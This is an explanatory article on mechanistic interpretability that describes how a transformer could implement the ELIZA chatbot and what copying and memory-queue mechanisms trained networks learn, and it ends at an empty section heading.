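# Comparing conversational neural networks with symbolic programs

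## What does it mean to explain a chatbot by an algorithm?

A chatbot is a computer system that holds a conversation in ordinary language. One of the first was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA is a symbolic program, which means that a person wrote it as explicit rules over discrete symbols, such as words and counters. If it gives an odd reply, anyone who has the program can find the rule responsible.

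Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such rules to look up. They run on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually so that the network predicts text better. Engineers choose the training objective, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody specifies in advance which algorithms the network will use. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know how the network produced a reply.

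One way to explain a chatbot by an algorithm is to write a program that would produce the chatbot's behaviour, then test whether the network does the same thing inside. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that makes and tests mechanism claims, which are claims that a network produces a behaviour by a particular internal procedure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network never had source code. The approach therefore assumes that some algorithm simpler than the whole network can explain the behaviour, and that a small part of the network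 carries it out, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) spells out.

### From a conversation to the next token

Most current chatbots use a type of network called a transformer, which handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the message.

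Nothing in this loop is specific to conversation. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Before each reply, the software joins all the messages and inserts markers that show who is speaking. In most models it then adds a marker that opens the chatbot's next turn. Without that last marker, the network may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The network learns these conventions in training, and they vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but one uses markers at the start and end of each user message, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. Either model does drastically worse with the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that places identical text under different roles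 (the speaker or source a message is attributed to, such as user, assistant or tool), lists the exact markers for every model tested because model families use entirely different tokens for the same role.

A plain transformer has no memory of the conversation separate from the token stream, so anything from the third turn that affects the thirtieth has to come from that stream. The stream includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, which can serve as a record of what has happened so far.

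Inside the network, every token position has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out representing the token alone. Small models use hundreds of numbers per position, large ones up to tens of thousands. Each layer adds something to this vector and passes it on. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

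where $h'_{\ell}$ is the sum of the first two terms. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel: one layer writes information into it, and the information stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the work of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position $i$, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It then gives each position $j$ a weight,

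$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

in which $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors with these weights and writes the result into the current position. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what information moves. $\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for the feedforward layer (a multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

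A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. An experimenter can record all of them and overwrite them during a computation, which makes it possible to test claims about the network's mechanism.

### Circuits, and the example of the induction head

A transformer can be drawn as a graph, with attention heads and feedforward layers as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a circuit as a description of a mechanism, and a description can be wrong or incomplete.

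The best-known small circuit centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, a model might be given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head gives most of its weight to the position whose recorded token matches the current one. That position is "sat", and the head raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The same steps then yield "on", "the" and "mat".

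The circuit needs two layers because the position of "sat" holds no information about "cat" until the first head puts it there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that ordinary attention heads come to work this way during standard training.

The rule holds whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads with sequences of random tokens, repeated once. Memorised phrases cannot help there, so a head that attends to the right place and promotes the right token must be applying something like the rule. A further check is to switch the heads off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this test on language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance,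 and a model of 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference, which is good evidence that these models depend on induction heads for this task. Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads account for most of what large models pick up from their context, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

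### One function, several algorithms

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means answering three questions: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry the algorithm out. His example was a cash register. It computes sums, perhaps by adding columns of digits from the right and carrying, as a child does with a pencil. Its parts may be gears or transistors, and someone who knew only about the gears would not know that the machine adds. Ku and colleagues apply the same three questions to language models. For the induction head, the function is to continue a repeated sequence, the algorithm is to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it, and the components are two particular heads in two particular layers.

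Knowing what output a machine gives for each input doesn't settle which algorithm it uses. Suppose a machine must report whether a list contains a duplicate. It could sort the list and compare neighbours, turning 3, 1, 4, 1 into 1, 1, 3, 4 and finding that the first two entries match. Or it could keep a tally for each number and stop when a tally reaches two. Both procedures give the same answer for every list, but the first stores an ordered list along the way and the second stores a set of tallies. Changing the tally for 1 from two back to one would make the counting procedure report no duplicate, but the same change can't be made to the sorting procedure because it keeps no tallies.

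In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that perform the same task by different procedures. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures by hand, four that sort and two that count, implemented each in a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva then compared activations, using a score that is near 1 when two procedures' activations are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are reliably distinguishable. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sorting and counting could therefore be distinguished by their activations even when the networks gave the same answers, at least in this case,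 where the experimenters built the networks and knew what to expect.

The same is true of models trained on text. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small language models, can both do this, but earlier studies had found that they use different circuits. Sun and Toneva's scores are consistent with that finding, at 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

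A chatbot's outputs provide some evidence about its algorithm, because algorithms differ in how they fail. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which the 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A program that adds one to a counter for each letter would not be more accurate at 30 than at 29, so the errors are strong evidence against that explanation, but much weaker evidence about what GPT-4 did instead.

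### Starting from the program, or from the circuit

According to Méloux and colleagues, a full explanation consists of an algorithm (the "what") and the place in the network where its steps happen (the "where"). Researchers can look for either first.

On the circuit-first route, researchers begin inside the network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual workflow. The researcher collects examples of a task, scores every connection by how much it contributes, and keeps the smallest set of high-scoring connections that still reproduces enough of the full network's performance, commonly 80% or more. How closely a circuit or explanation matches the full network is called its faithfulness. The researcher asks what algorithm the circuit carries out only after finding it. The standard example is the John-and-Mary task. According to *Agentic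 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the original 2022 study traced the task by hand to 26 attention heads and sorted them by role, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy a name to the output.

The program-first route instead starts with a proposed algorithm. The researcher lists the algorithm's variables (a tally, say, or a position in a queue) and searches the network's activations for something that behaves as each variable should. A later section formally defines what it takes for a network to "implement" an algorithm in this sense.

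The names for these routes are inconsistent. Sun and Toneva call the program-first route "top-down". In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) call their own approach "bottom-up", although they start by asking which explicit mechanisms could solve the task.

Program-first work needs a candidate algorithm, but there is no systematic way to find one, and for a complex task it may be unclear what a plausible candidate would look like. A good match is also necessary but not sufficient, since a network can match a proposed algorithm without running it. Circuit-first work doesn't require a guess at the start, but turning a diagram of heads into an algorithm takes a great deal of manual effort. Circuit-first work also tends to assume that a task has a single mechanism. The usual workflow averages its scores over all the examples and returns one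 circuit, whether or not the network handles every example the same way.

Conversation makes the second route even harder. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of one specific token, as Barez and colleagues observe. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a chatbot's habit of returning to something the user mentioned ten turns ago, remains difficult to isolate and summarise. A program can describe that habit in a line or two, which is a practical reason to start from programs when studying dialogue.

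### Why a rule-based chatbot comes first

If the difficulty with the program-first route is finding a candidate program, it makes sense to start with a chatbot whose program is already written down. Friedman and colleagues chose ELIZA. Earlier work had shown how transformers could sort a list or recognise a formal language, mostly with a single sentence as input. ELIZA is also simple, but it holds a conversation. It produces most of its replies by matching the user's latest sentence against a list of patterns. Two other mechanisms use the conversation history. One varies the reply when the same pattern comes up again, and the other stores certain remarks to bring up later. As in a modern chatbot, the input is a single sequence containing the whole conversation, with one marker before each user message and another before each reply.

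Because the program is known, an experimenter can generate as many training conversations as needed, knows the correct reply at every turn, and can see which part of the task a network gets wrong. The comparison is still a real test because a transformer could produce the replies that ELIZA's rules require in more than one way. For example, to choose the next variation of an answer, it might count how often a pattern has occurred, or it might find its last answer to that pattern in the token stream and move on to the next one. Both methods produce the same conversation, much as sorting and counting gave the same result for a list.

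ELIZA also differs substantially from the chatbots people now use, as Friedman and colleagues note. It is deterministic, with exactly one correct reply at each point, whereas real chatbots learn from text in which many different replies would be acceptable. The researchers did not examine whether openly available conversational models use the mechanisms they studied, partly because it is difficult to make such a model follow ELIZA's rules without further training.

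## How could a transformer run the ELIZA program?

### The program and its script

ELIZA consists of a small program and a separate file of rules called the script. Weizenbaum (1966) treated the script as data, so a new script could change the subject of the conversation, or even its language, without changing the program. The best-known script made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can reflect almost any remark back to the speaker without seeming ignorant of the world.

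Each rule consists of a template and a reassembly rule. The template is a pattern such as 0 YOU 0 ME, where each 0 matches any number of words, including none. This template splits "It seems like you hate me" into "It seems like", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule gives the form of the reply. Here it is *What makes you think I 3 you?*, where 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA answers "What makes you think I hate you?" ELIZA doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so it would answer "It seems like you photocopy me" with "What makes you think I photocopy you?" The script also lists word swaps, such as "my" for "your", which ELIZA applies to every sentence.

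Several templates can fit the same sentence, so the script ranks them. Weizenbaum attached the ranks to keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" can outrank "I", because he thought that people who talk about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. Friedman and colleagues leave out keywords and rank the templates directly. The highest-ranked template that fits supplies the reply, and a "null" template covers sentences that fit no other template.

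ELIZA has two mechanisms that use the conversation history. The first cycles through replies. A template can have a list of reassembly rules, and ELIZA moves one place down the list each time it uses the template, returning to the top after the last rule. The first "sorry" gets "Please don't apologize", and the second gets "Apologies aren't necessary". The second mechanism is a memory queue. When a sentence contains "my" and fits a special memory template, ELIZA answers it and also adds it to the queue. When a later sentence fits no template, ELIZA removes the oldest remark from the queue and builds a reply from it. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on, "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there.

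Friedman and colleagues' version of ELIZA is close to the 1966 program but simplified to keep it deterministic. It recalls a remark whenever it can and takes the recall rules in a fixed order. Weizenbaum wrote that recall in the original also depended on "a certain counting mechanism" being in a particular state, and that ELIZA chose its memory rules at random. Researchers rediscovered the source code in 2020, and Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, reports that the choice actually depends on a number computed from the last word the user typed. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, have since restored the program on the time-sharing system it was written for.

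### RASP, a language for describing transformers

A program written by hand as transformer weights would be unreadable. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. A programmer who solves a task in RASP has shown, at least in outline, that a transformer can solve it too.

A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and turns them into new sequences of the same length. *Element-wise* operations change each position separately, for instance by adding one to every number. They stand for the feedforward layers. To move information between positions, a program must use two operations together. *Select* compares every pair of positions and records in a table $S$ whether the pair meets some condition, with $S_{ij}=1$ if position $i$ should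 read from position $j$ and $0$ otherwise. *Aggregate* then averages a sequence of values $v$ over the selected positions:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}.$$

In RASP, a select and an aggregate operation together perform the function of one attention head. According to *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler for RASP programs, the program's sequences roughly correspond to the contents of the residual stream.

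For example, suppose a program must count how often each letter occurs in "hello". For each position, it selects every position that holds the same letter, then counts the selected positions. The result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In a chatbot's transformer, each position can only use information from itself and earlier positions, so the program needs the causal version of the language, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses for models that predict the next token. In that version, the count for the first "l" doesn't include the second, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

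Counting takes an extra step because an attention head produces averages, not totals. If it spreads its attention evenly over $c$ positions, each gets a weight of $1/c$, and the feedforward layer has to convert $1/c$ back into $c$. In Friedman and colleagues' construction, that layer uses a look-up table whose size must be chosen in advance. Most of the construction's limits come from this fixed size.

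A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires. But RASP places almost no restriction on element-wise operations. Weiss and colleagues justify this with a classic result that a large enough feedforward network can approximate practically any function. Friedman and colleagues rely on the same freedom and do not work out weights for these operations, so one simple-looking line of their code could require a very wide layer.

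### Splitting the conversation and matching templates

The network first has to split the conversation into turns. At each position, an attention head counts the message markers so far, so every token of the third message gets the number 3. Later heads can use these numbers to read from only one message. Another head counts the tokens so far with the same message number, which gives each token its place within its message. The construction needs no other information about position, because attending only to the tokens so far is enough to make these counts possible.

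Template matching is harder. The natural tool is a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. If $q_{t-1}$ is the current state and $\sigma_t$ the next symbol, the new state is

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed table of transitions. For an ELIZA template, the state records how much of the template the sentence has matched so far. The difficulty is that an automaton takes one step per word, whereas a transformer processes all the words at once and has the same number of layers however long the sentence is. Giving the network one layer per word would work only up to some length.

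Friedman and colleagues avoid this problem by making the layers step through the template instead of the sentence. Layer $\ell$ determines, for every position at once, whether the text up to that position matches the first $\ell$ symbols of the template. If symbol $\ell$ is a wildcard, the earlier symbols only need to have matched somewhere to the left. One attention head checks this by averaging a yes-or-no flag over the earlier positions, since any average above zero means at least one match. If symbol $\ell$ is a word, that word must be at the current position, and the earlier symbols must have matched up to the position immediately before it. A second head checks for that earlier match by looking one position back.

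A shortcut handles a wildcard and the word after it in the same layer. In the template a0b0, each letter stands for a word and 0 is a wildcard. The correct split of the input accbabc is a, cc, b, abc.

| Input | a | c | c | b | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | a | a0 | a0 | a0 | a0 | a0 | a0 |
| First feedforward layer | | | | a0b | | a0b | |
| Second attention layer | | | | | a0b0 | a0b0 | a0b0 |
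| Part of the template | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After the opening "a", every position matches a0. The feedforward layer then identifies the two positions that match a0 and hold a "b". The second attention layer marks every position to the right of the first of these as matching the whole template, a0b0. The second "b" therefore has two possible labels, a0b and a0b0. The construction keeps the longer one, which correctly places this "b" in the final wildcard.

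The labels are sometimes wrong at this stage. The template 0ab should split bacaab into baca, a and b. But the network reads from left to right, and when it labels each of the first two occurrences of "a", it has no information about whether the next letter is "b". It therefore labels the letters 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, marking both as the start of "ab" when they belong to the wildcard. The later steps that write the reply have to correct for this.

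The basic method needs as many layers as the longest template has symbols. The shortcut, together with extra heads that check several consecutive words at once, reduces this to the number of wildcards. The same heads can serve all the templates, but the network must store a separate state for each template at every position, so its vectors grow in proportion to the size of the script. The network processes all the messages in parallel, so it also has the matches for every earlier user message, which the history mechanisms need.

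### Choosing the next rule in the list

Once the network has found the highest-ranked template that fits, it must choose a rule from that template's list. If the list has $M$ rules and the template is being used for the $i$-th time, the correct rule is number $i \bmod M$, the remainder after dividing $i$ by $M$.

An attention head could count how often the template has matched, and a feedforward layer could convert the count into a remainder. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use this method in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to simulate a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. The feedforward layer has to store the correct remainder for every count it might receive, and each template may have a list of a different length. Friedman and colleagues therefore expect the method to become less reliable as conversations grow longer.

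Alternatively, the network can match ELIZA's earlier replies against the reassembly rules, just as it matched the user's sentences against templates. It finds its most recent reply to this template, identifies the rule that produced it and moves on to the next. It does not need to count the template's earlier occurrences. However, each rule must be recognisable from its output, so the method fails if the same rule appears twice in a list. With the list "Go on", "I see", "Go on", "Why?", for example, the reply after "Go on" could be either "I see" or "Why?".

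The two methods give different replies if someone edits an earlier reply in the transcript. A network that counts the user's messages would be unaffected by the edit, while a network that reads its own last answer would continue from the edited reply.

### Writing the reply

The network writes the reply one token at a time, and at each step it must compute its current position in the reassembly rule. Suppose the template a0bb0 has split aaabbab into a, aa, b, b and ab, and the rule is c2d5. The reply is "c", the second part, "d" and the fifth part, which gives caadab. These four pieces of the reply have lengths 1, 2, 1 and 2, so they end after 1, 3, 4 and 6 letters. If the network has already written two letters, it has copied one letter of the second piece, and the next letter is the other "a".

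For a fixed word such as "c" or "d", that is all the information the network needs. To copy from the user's sentence, it must also find the right token, and Friedman and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

An induction head would search by content. It would look in the relevant part of the user's sentence for the last few tokens copied so far, then copy the token that follows them. This works as long as those few tokens occur only once. The network could instead search by position. It can calculate the position of the next token from where that part of the sentence starts and how many tokens it has already copied, then attend to that position directly.

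The two methods come apart when the user's words contain a repetition. Take the template a0b0, the rule h2 and the input acdecdfbg. The second part is cdecdf, so the correct reply is hcdecdf. After writing "h", a network that matches two letters at a time would proceed like this:

| Letter to copy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters copied | none | c | cd | de | ec | cd |
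| Copied by a two-letter match | c | d | e | c | d | **e** |
| Calculated position in the input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Copied by position | c | d | e | c | d | f |

At the sixth letter, the last two letters are "cd", which occurs twice in the input, once before "e" and once before "f". The head cannot distinguish the two occurrences. In this construction it takes the earlier one and wrongly writes "e".

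Matching three letters would solve this case, because "ecd" occurs only once. But a longer repetition would bring the problem back, and the size of the network's vectors limits how many previous tokens it can store at each position. Copying by position works however long the repetition is, but it depends on exact arithmetic. Friedman and colleagues cite *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* for the argument that such arithmetic is hard for transformers to learn and may not generalize to longer sequences.

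### Keeping a queue of remarks

The last mechanism is the memory queue. Template matching already identifies which sentences add a remark to the queue and which fit no template. When an unmatched sentence arrives, the network still has to compute whether the queue contains anything and, if so, which remark is next.

The network can't track the number of remarks in the queue just by adding one for each stored remark and subtracting one for each unmatched sentence, because an unmatched sentence does nothing when the queue is already empty. Suppose the user types one unmatched sentence, then two remarks about "my" something, then another unmatched sentence. The running total goes −1, 0, 1, 0, but the queue holds 0, 1, 2 and then 1 remark, since the first sentence removed nothing.

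Liu and colleagues studied this problem as a "gridworld", an automaton whose states lie in a line from 0 to $S$. One kind of input moves it a step right and the other moves it a step left, unless it is already at that end of the line. In Friedman and colleagues' adaptation, the state is the number of remarks in the queue, and an unmatched sentence triggers a recall only if the state goes down.

Following the automaton step by step would take too many layers. Liu and colleagues' network instead finds the last time the automaton was at either end of the line, because ordinary addition gives the right answer from then on. It searches back through the running totals until it has found $S+1$ different values. Whichever came later, the highest of these totals or the lowest, marks a moment when the automaton was at the corresponding end. Suppose the queue in the example has room for two remarks,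 so $S=2$ and the three totals are −1, 0 and 1. The highest came after the lowest, so the queue must have been full then, with two remarks. The total has since fallen by one, which leaves one remark, the correct answer.

This takes two attention layers. The first computes the running totals. The second uses about $2S$ heads, each of which attends to the latest position with one total, from $S$ below the current one to $S$ above it. A queue with room for four remarks would need about eight heads, and one with room for a hundred would need about two hundred. The feedforward part then has to compare these heads' outputs, and in Liu and colleagues' proof it gets either deeper or exponentially wider as $S$ grows, so the number of attention layers understates how much computation the method needs.

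Reading earlier replies is again simpler. When ELIZA recalls a remark, it uses one of a few known recall rules, so the network can recognise and count its earlier recalls. If there have been fewer recalls than stored remarks, the queue isn't empty, and the number of recalls shows which remark comes next. This method needs fewer heads. It doesn't limit how many remarks can wait in the queue at once, but it limits how many the user can add over the whole conversation, because the network must represent that number to find the right remark.

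The construction as a whole has similar limits. Its builder must set a maximum number of messages and a maximum message length, because the look-up tables that produce those counts are finite. Friedman and colleagues would expect a trained network that counted the same way to fail on conversations with more messages, or longer messages, than any in its training data.

### When ELIZA needs to write out its work

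The construction so far leaves out PRE, a rule in Weizenbaum's original script that rewrites the user's sentence and then passes the new version to a different keyword. He meant it for small jobs, such as treating "you're" as a case of "you". But the second keyword can have a PRE rule of its own, so a script can rewrite a sentence any number of times before it replies.

In *ELIZA is Turing Complete*, Hay and Millican (2022) showed that ELIZA can carry out any computation that a computer can, given unlimited time and memory. The standard model for such claims is the Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of instructions that depend on the machine's current state. In Hay and Millican's scripts, the sentence is the tape, a pair of asterisks marks the square under the head, the keywords are the states, and each PRE rule carries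 out one instruction.

One example script decides whether a string of As and Bs is a palindrome. Given A B B A, the script erases the first letter and moves to the far end, using the current keyword to record which letter it erased. If the last letter is the same, the script erases that too, returns to the start and repeats. The user sees only the answer, TRUE. No finite-state automaton can recognise palindromes of every length, so PRE lets ELIZA do something its templates could not do alone.

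A transformer can't run every PRE script without writing intermediate text. Its fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps for each token, and a PRE script may need thousands of steps before the first word of its reply. Friedman and colleagues solve this by having the network output each rewritten version of the sentence, along with a note of the new keyword, and then read that back as its next input. The method resembles chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It is slow because the network copies out the whole tape at every step, so simulating a Turing machine for $T$ steps takes about $T^2$ tokens.

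The result is also somewhat idealised. The network's look-up tables have a fixed size, so a given network could handle only computations up to a certain length, and longer ones would need a larger network. Hay and Millican make a similar point about Weizenbaum's computer, which could not have run every possible script in 1966.

### What a construction proves

Such a construction proves that some arrangement of attention heads and feedforward layers can produce ELIZA's replies, within the stated limits on length. It also shows how many heads and layers are enough, though a cleverer design might need fewer. It cannot show that training would ever produce this arrangement. Friedman and colleagues say that their list of mechanisms is not exhaustive and may not include the ones that trained networks use.

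*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes another transformer built by hand, for a task that resembles ELIZA's. The input gives one worked example and then a new case. The example might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should then write "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Like ELIZA, it has to cut a sentence into parts and put them together in a new order. Unlike ELIZA, which is given its templates, the network has to infer the template from the example. Some of the test cases are strings of random symbols, so knowledge of English doesn't help.

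Smolensky and colleagues wrote their solution as condition-and-action rules in a Turing-complete language, and a compiler turned the rules into weights. In each layer, matching queries with keys tests a rule's condition, and the value vectors carry out its action. Their construction goes further than the ELIZA one, which exists as RASP-style code and not as a finished network. However, their transformer is not quite standard, because its attention picks out single positions instead of spreading over many, and it has no feedforward layers. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work addresses what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

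Liu and colleagues studied both questions using automata much simpler than ELIZA. They trained transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. In networks trained on the gridworld, some heads attended to the last visit to either end of the line, much as they would in the construction, though Liu and colleagues did not claim that the rest of the network followed it too. Training was unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. When deciding whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, the networks also did worse if that number had been rare in the training data. A network that counts the ones and then looks up the answer would make that kind of mistake, but a step-by-step automaton would not.

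The ELIZA constructions lead to similar predictions. A network that copies by content should make errors when phrases repeat, and one that copies by position should make them when passages are long.

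## Which mechanisms do transformers trained on ELIZA conversations learn?

### The training conversations

To test predictions like these, Friedman and colleagues generated artificial ELIZA conversations and trained transformers on them from scratch. The networks had eight layers, twelve attention heads per layer and 768 numbers at each token position. They used GPT-2's design without its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position in the sequence. The hand-built construction also omits them. Training scored the networks only on ELIZA's replies, so they did not have to learn to predict the user's messages.

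The conversations use the 26 lowercase letters in place of English words, and the script is also random. It has a null template and 31 others with two to four wildcards each. A template can have up to five reassembly rules. To produce a user message, the generating program picks a template and fills each wildcard with up to ten random letters. It adds turns until the conversation reaches 512 tokens. Friedman and colleagues trained three networks from different random starting points on 100,000 conversations and tested them on another 20,000.

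Each conversation draws heavily on a few templates because purely random turns would rarely have used ELIZA's two history mechanisms. This repetition makes some lists of rules run out and start again. The template that stores remarks in a queue comes up more often than the others, and the queue never holds more than four remarks.

Every reassembly rule begins with its own two-letter prefix. Prefix accuracy is the share of replies that begin with the right two letters, which shows how often the network chose the right rule. Full-reply accuracy is the share of replies in which every letter is right. If the correct reply is qfcdecdf and the network writes qfcdecde, it has chosen the right rule but made a copying error.

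### Where the errors occur

The networks soon chose the right rule almost every time, except when the null template applied. They took longer to get whole replies right. At the end of training, their accuracy was high but not perfect, and it was slightly lower on later turns than on the first.

Many of the remaining errors involved copying. Accuracy fell considerably as the total number of letters to copy increased, but only slightly as the reply combined more separate passages.

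The transformers also made errors when recalling remarks from the memory queue. They were less accurate when the stored remark was further back in the conversation, which suggests trouble copying over long distances. They were also less accurate when the conversation had already included more storing and recalling, which suggests trouble tracking the queue. But a remark from far back will often have more queue activity after it, so these correlations can't fully separate the two problems.

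The errors on the null template had a clearer pattern. The networks answered unmatched sentences perfectly if the user had not yet said anything that belonged in the queue. Accuracy fell as the number of stored remarks rose. The difficult case was when ELIZA had already recalled every stored remark, so the queue was empty and the correct reply was a null one.

### Copying by content or by position

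A network can find the next letter to copy by matching the last few letters it wrote or by calculating the letter's position. These methods rarely give different results on the main training data. Only about 5% of passages of ten random letters repeat a two-letter sequence, so a network that matches two letters would almost always copy correctly.

Friedman and colleagues therefore generated four more datasets, which were simpler and differed in how much repetition they contained. Each conversation had one turn, and there were 15 templates plus the null template. Each of the 15 had two wildcards and one rule, which copied the passages matched by both wildcards. These passages could be up to 20 letters long. Each dataset had 32,000 training conversations and 16,000 test conversations.

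A parameter called $\alpha$ controlled the repetition. For each passage, the program first drew a set of 26 letter probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities, and then drew the letters using those probabilities. When $\alpha$ is small, a few letters get nearly all the probability. When it is large, all 26 are about equally likely. It follows from the definition of the distribution that two letters drawn for the same passage are identical with probability

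$$P(\text{same letter}) = \frac{\alpha + 1}{26\alpha + 1}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Chance that two letters in a passage are the same |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |

The networks trained at $\alpha = 100$ did well on similar data, but their accuracy dropped severely on more repetitive passages, as it would if they were copying by content. The networks trained at $\alpha = 0.01$ did poorly on less repetitive passages. Training at $\alpha = 0.1$ gave the best results across the four datasets, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that a network needs a moderate amount of repetition to learn a robust mechanism.

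They do not explain why the most repetitive data were worse. One likely reason is that when a passage is mostly one letter, a network can copy from the wrong position and still write the right letter. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) makes this point about strings of a single repeated letter, where confusing two positions causes an error only if one of them is the end of the string. At $\alpha = 0.1$, sequences repeat often enough for content matching to fail, but the letters still vary enough that copying from the wrong position can produce the wrong letter.

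Friedman and colleagues gave the same networks passages of up to 50 letters to test the prediction that copying by position would work less well on long passages. The networks trained on less repetitive data, with $\alpha$ of 1 or more, handled the longer passages better, as expected if they rely more on content.

### What the attention scores add

Friedman and colleagues looked for the mechanisms more directly by examining the attention heads in the final layer. At each copying step, they compared the current query's average pre-softmax scores for two kinds of key. The first kind came from a token at the wrong position that followed the same letters as those just written. The second came from a token at the right position that followed different letters. A higher score for the first kind indicates matching by content, and a higher score for the second indicates matching by position.

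In the networks trained with $\alpha$ of 1 or more, content scored higher than position when at least three preceding letters matched. Three letters would usually be enough to identify one place in the passage in such data. If 20-letter passages are drawn evenly from the alphabet, about a fifth of them repeat a two-letter sequence, but only about 1% repeat a three-letter sequence. The $\alpha = 0.1$ networks, which generalised best, were the only ones in which position scored higher even for the longest match tested.

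No network used position alone. In all of them, the content score rose with the length of the match. Most of the twelve final-layer heads in each network showed similar patterns, and none corresponded cleanly to a single mechanism. The paper defines the sign of the difference in opposite ways for the average and for the individual heads, so the direction of the difference is unclear. This report follows the wording of the paper's main text.

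These observational scores show which tokens the final-layer heads would favour, but Friedman and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention changed the copied letter. Earlier layers may also do part of the copying. The behavioural results are therefore the stronger evidence that training data affect how a network copies, while the attention scores offer a plausible but incomplete account of the mechanism.

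### Repetition in other copying experiments

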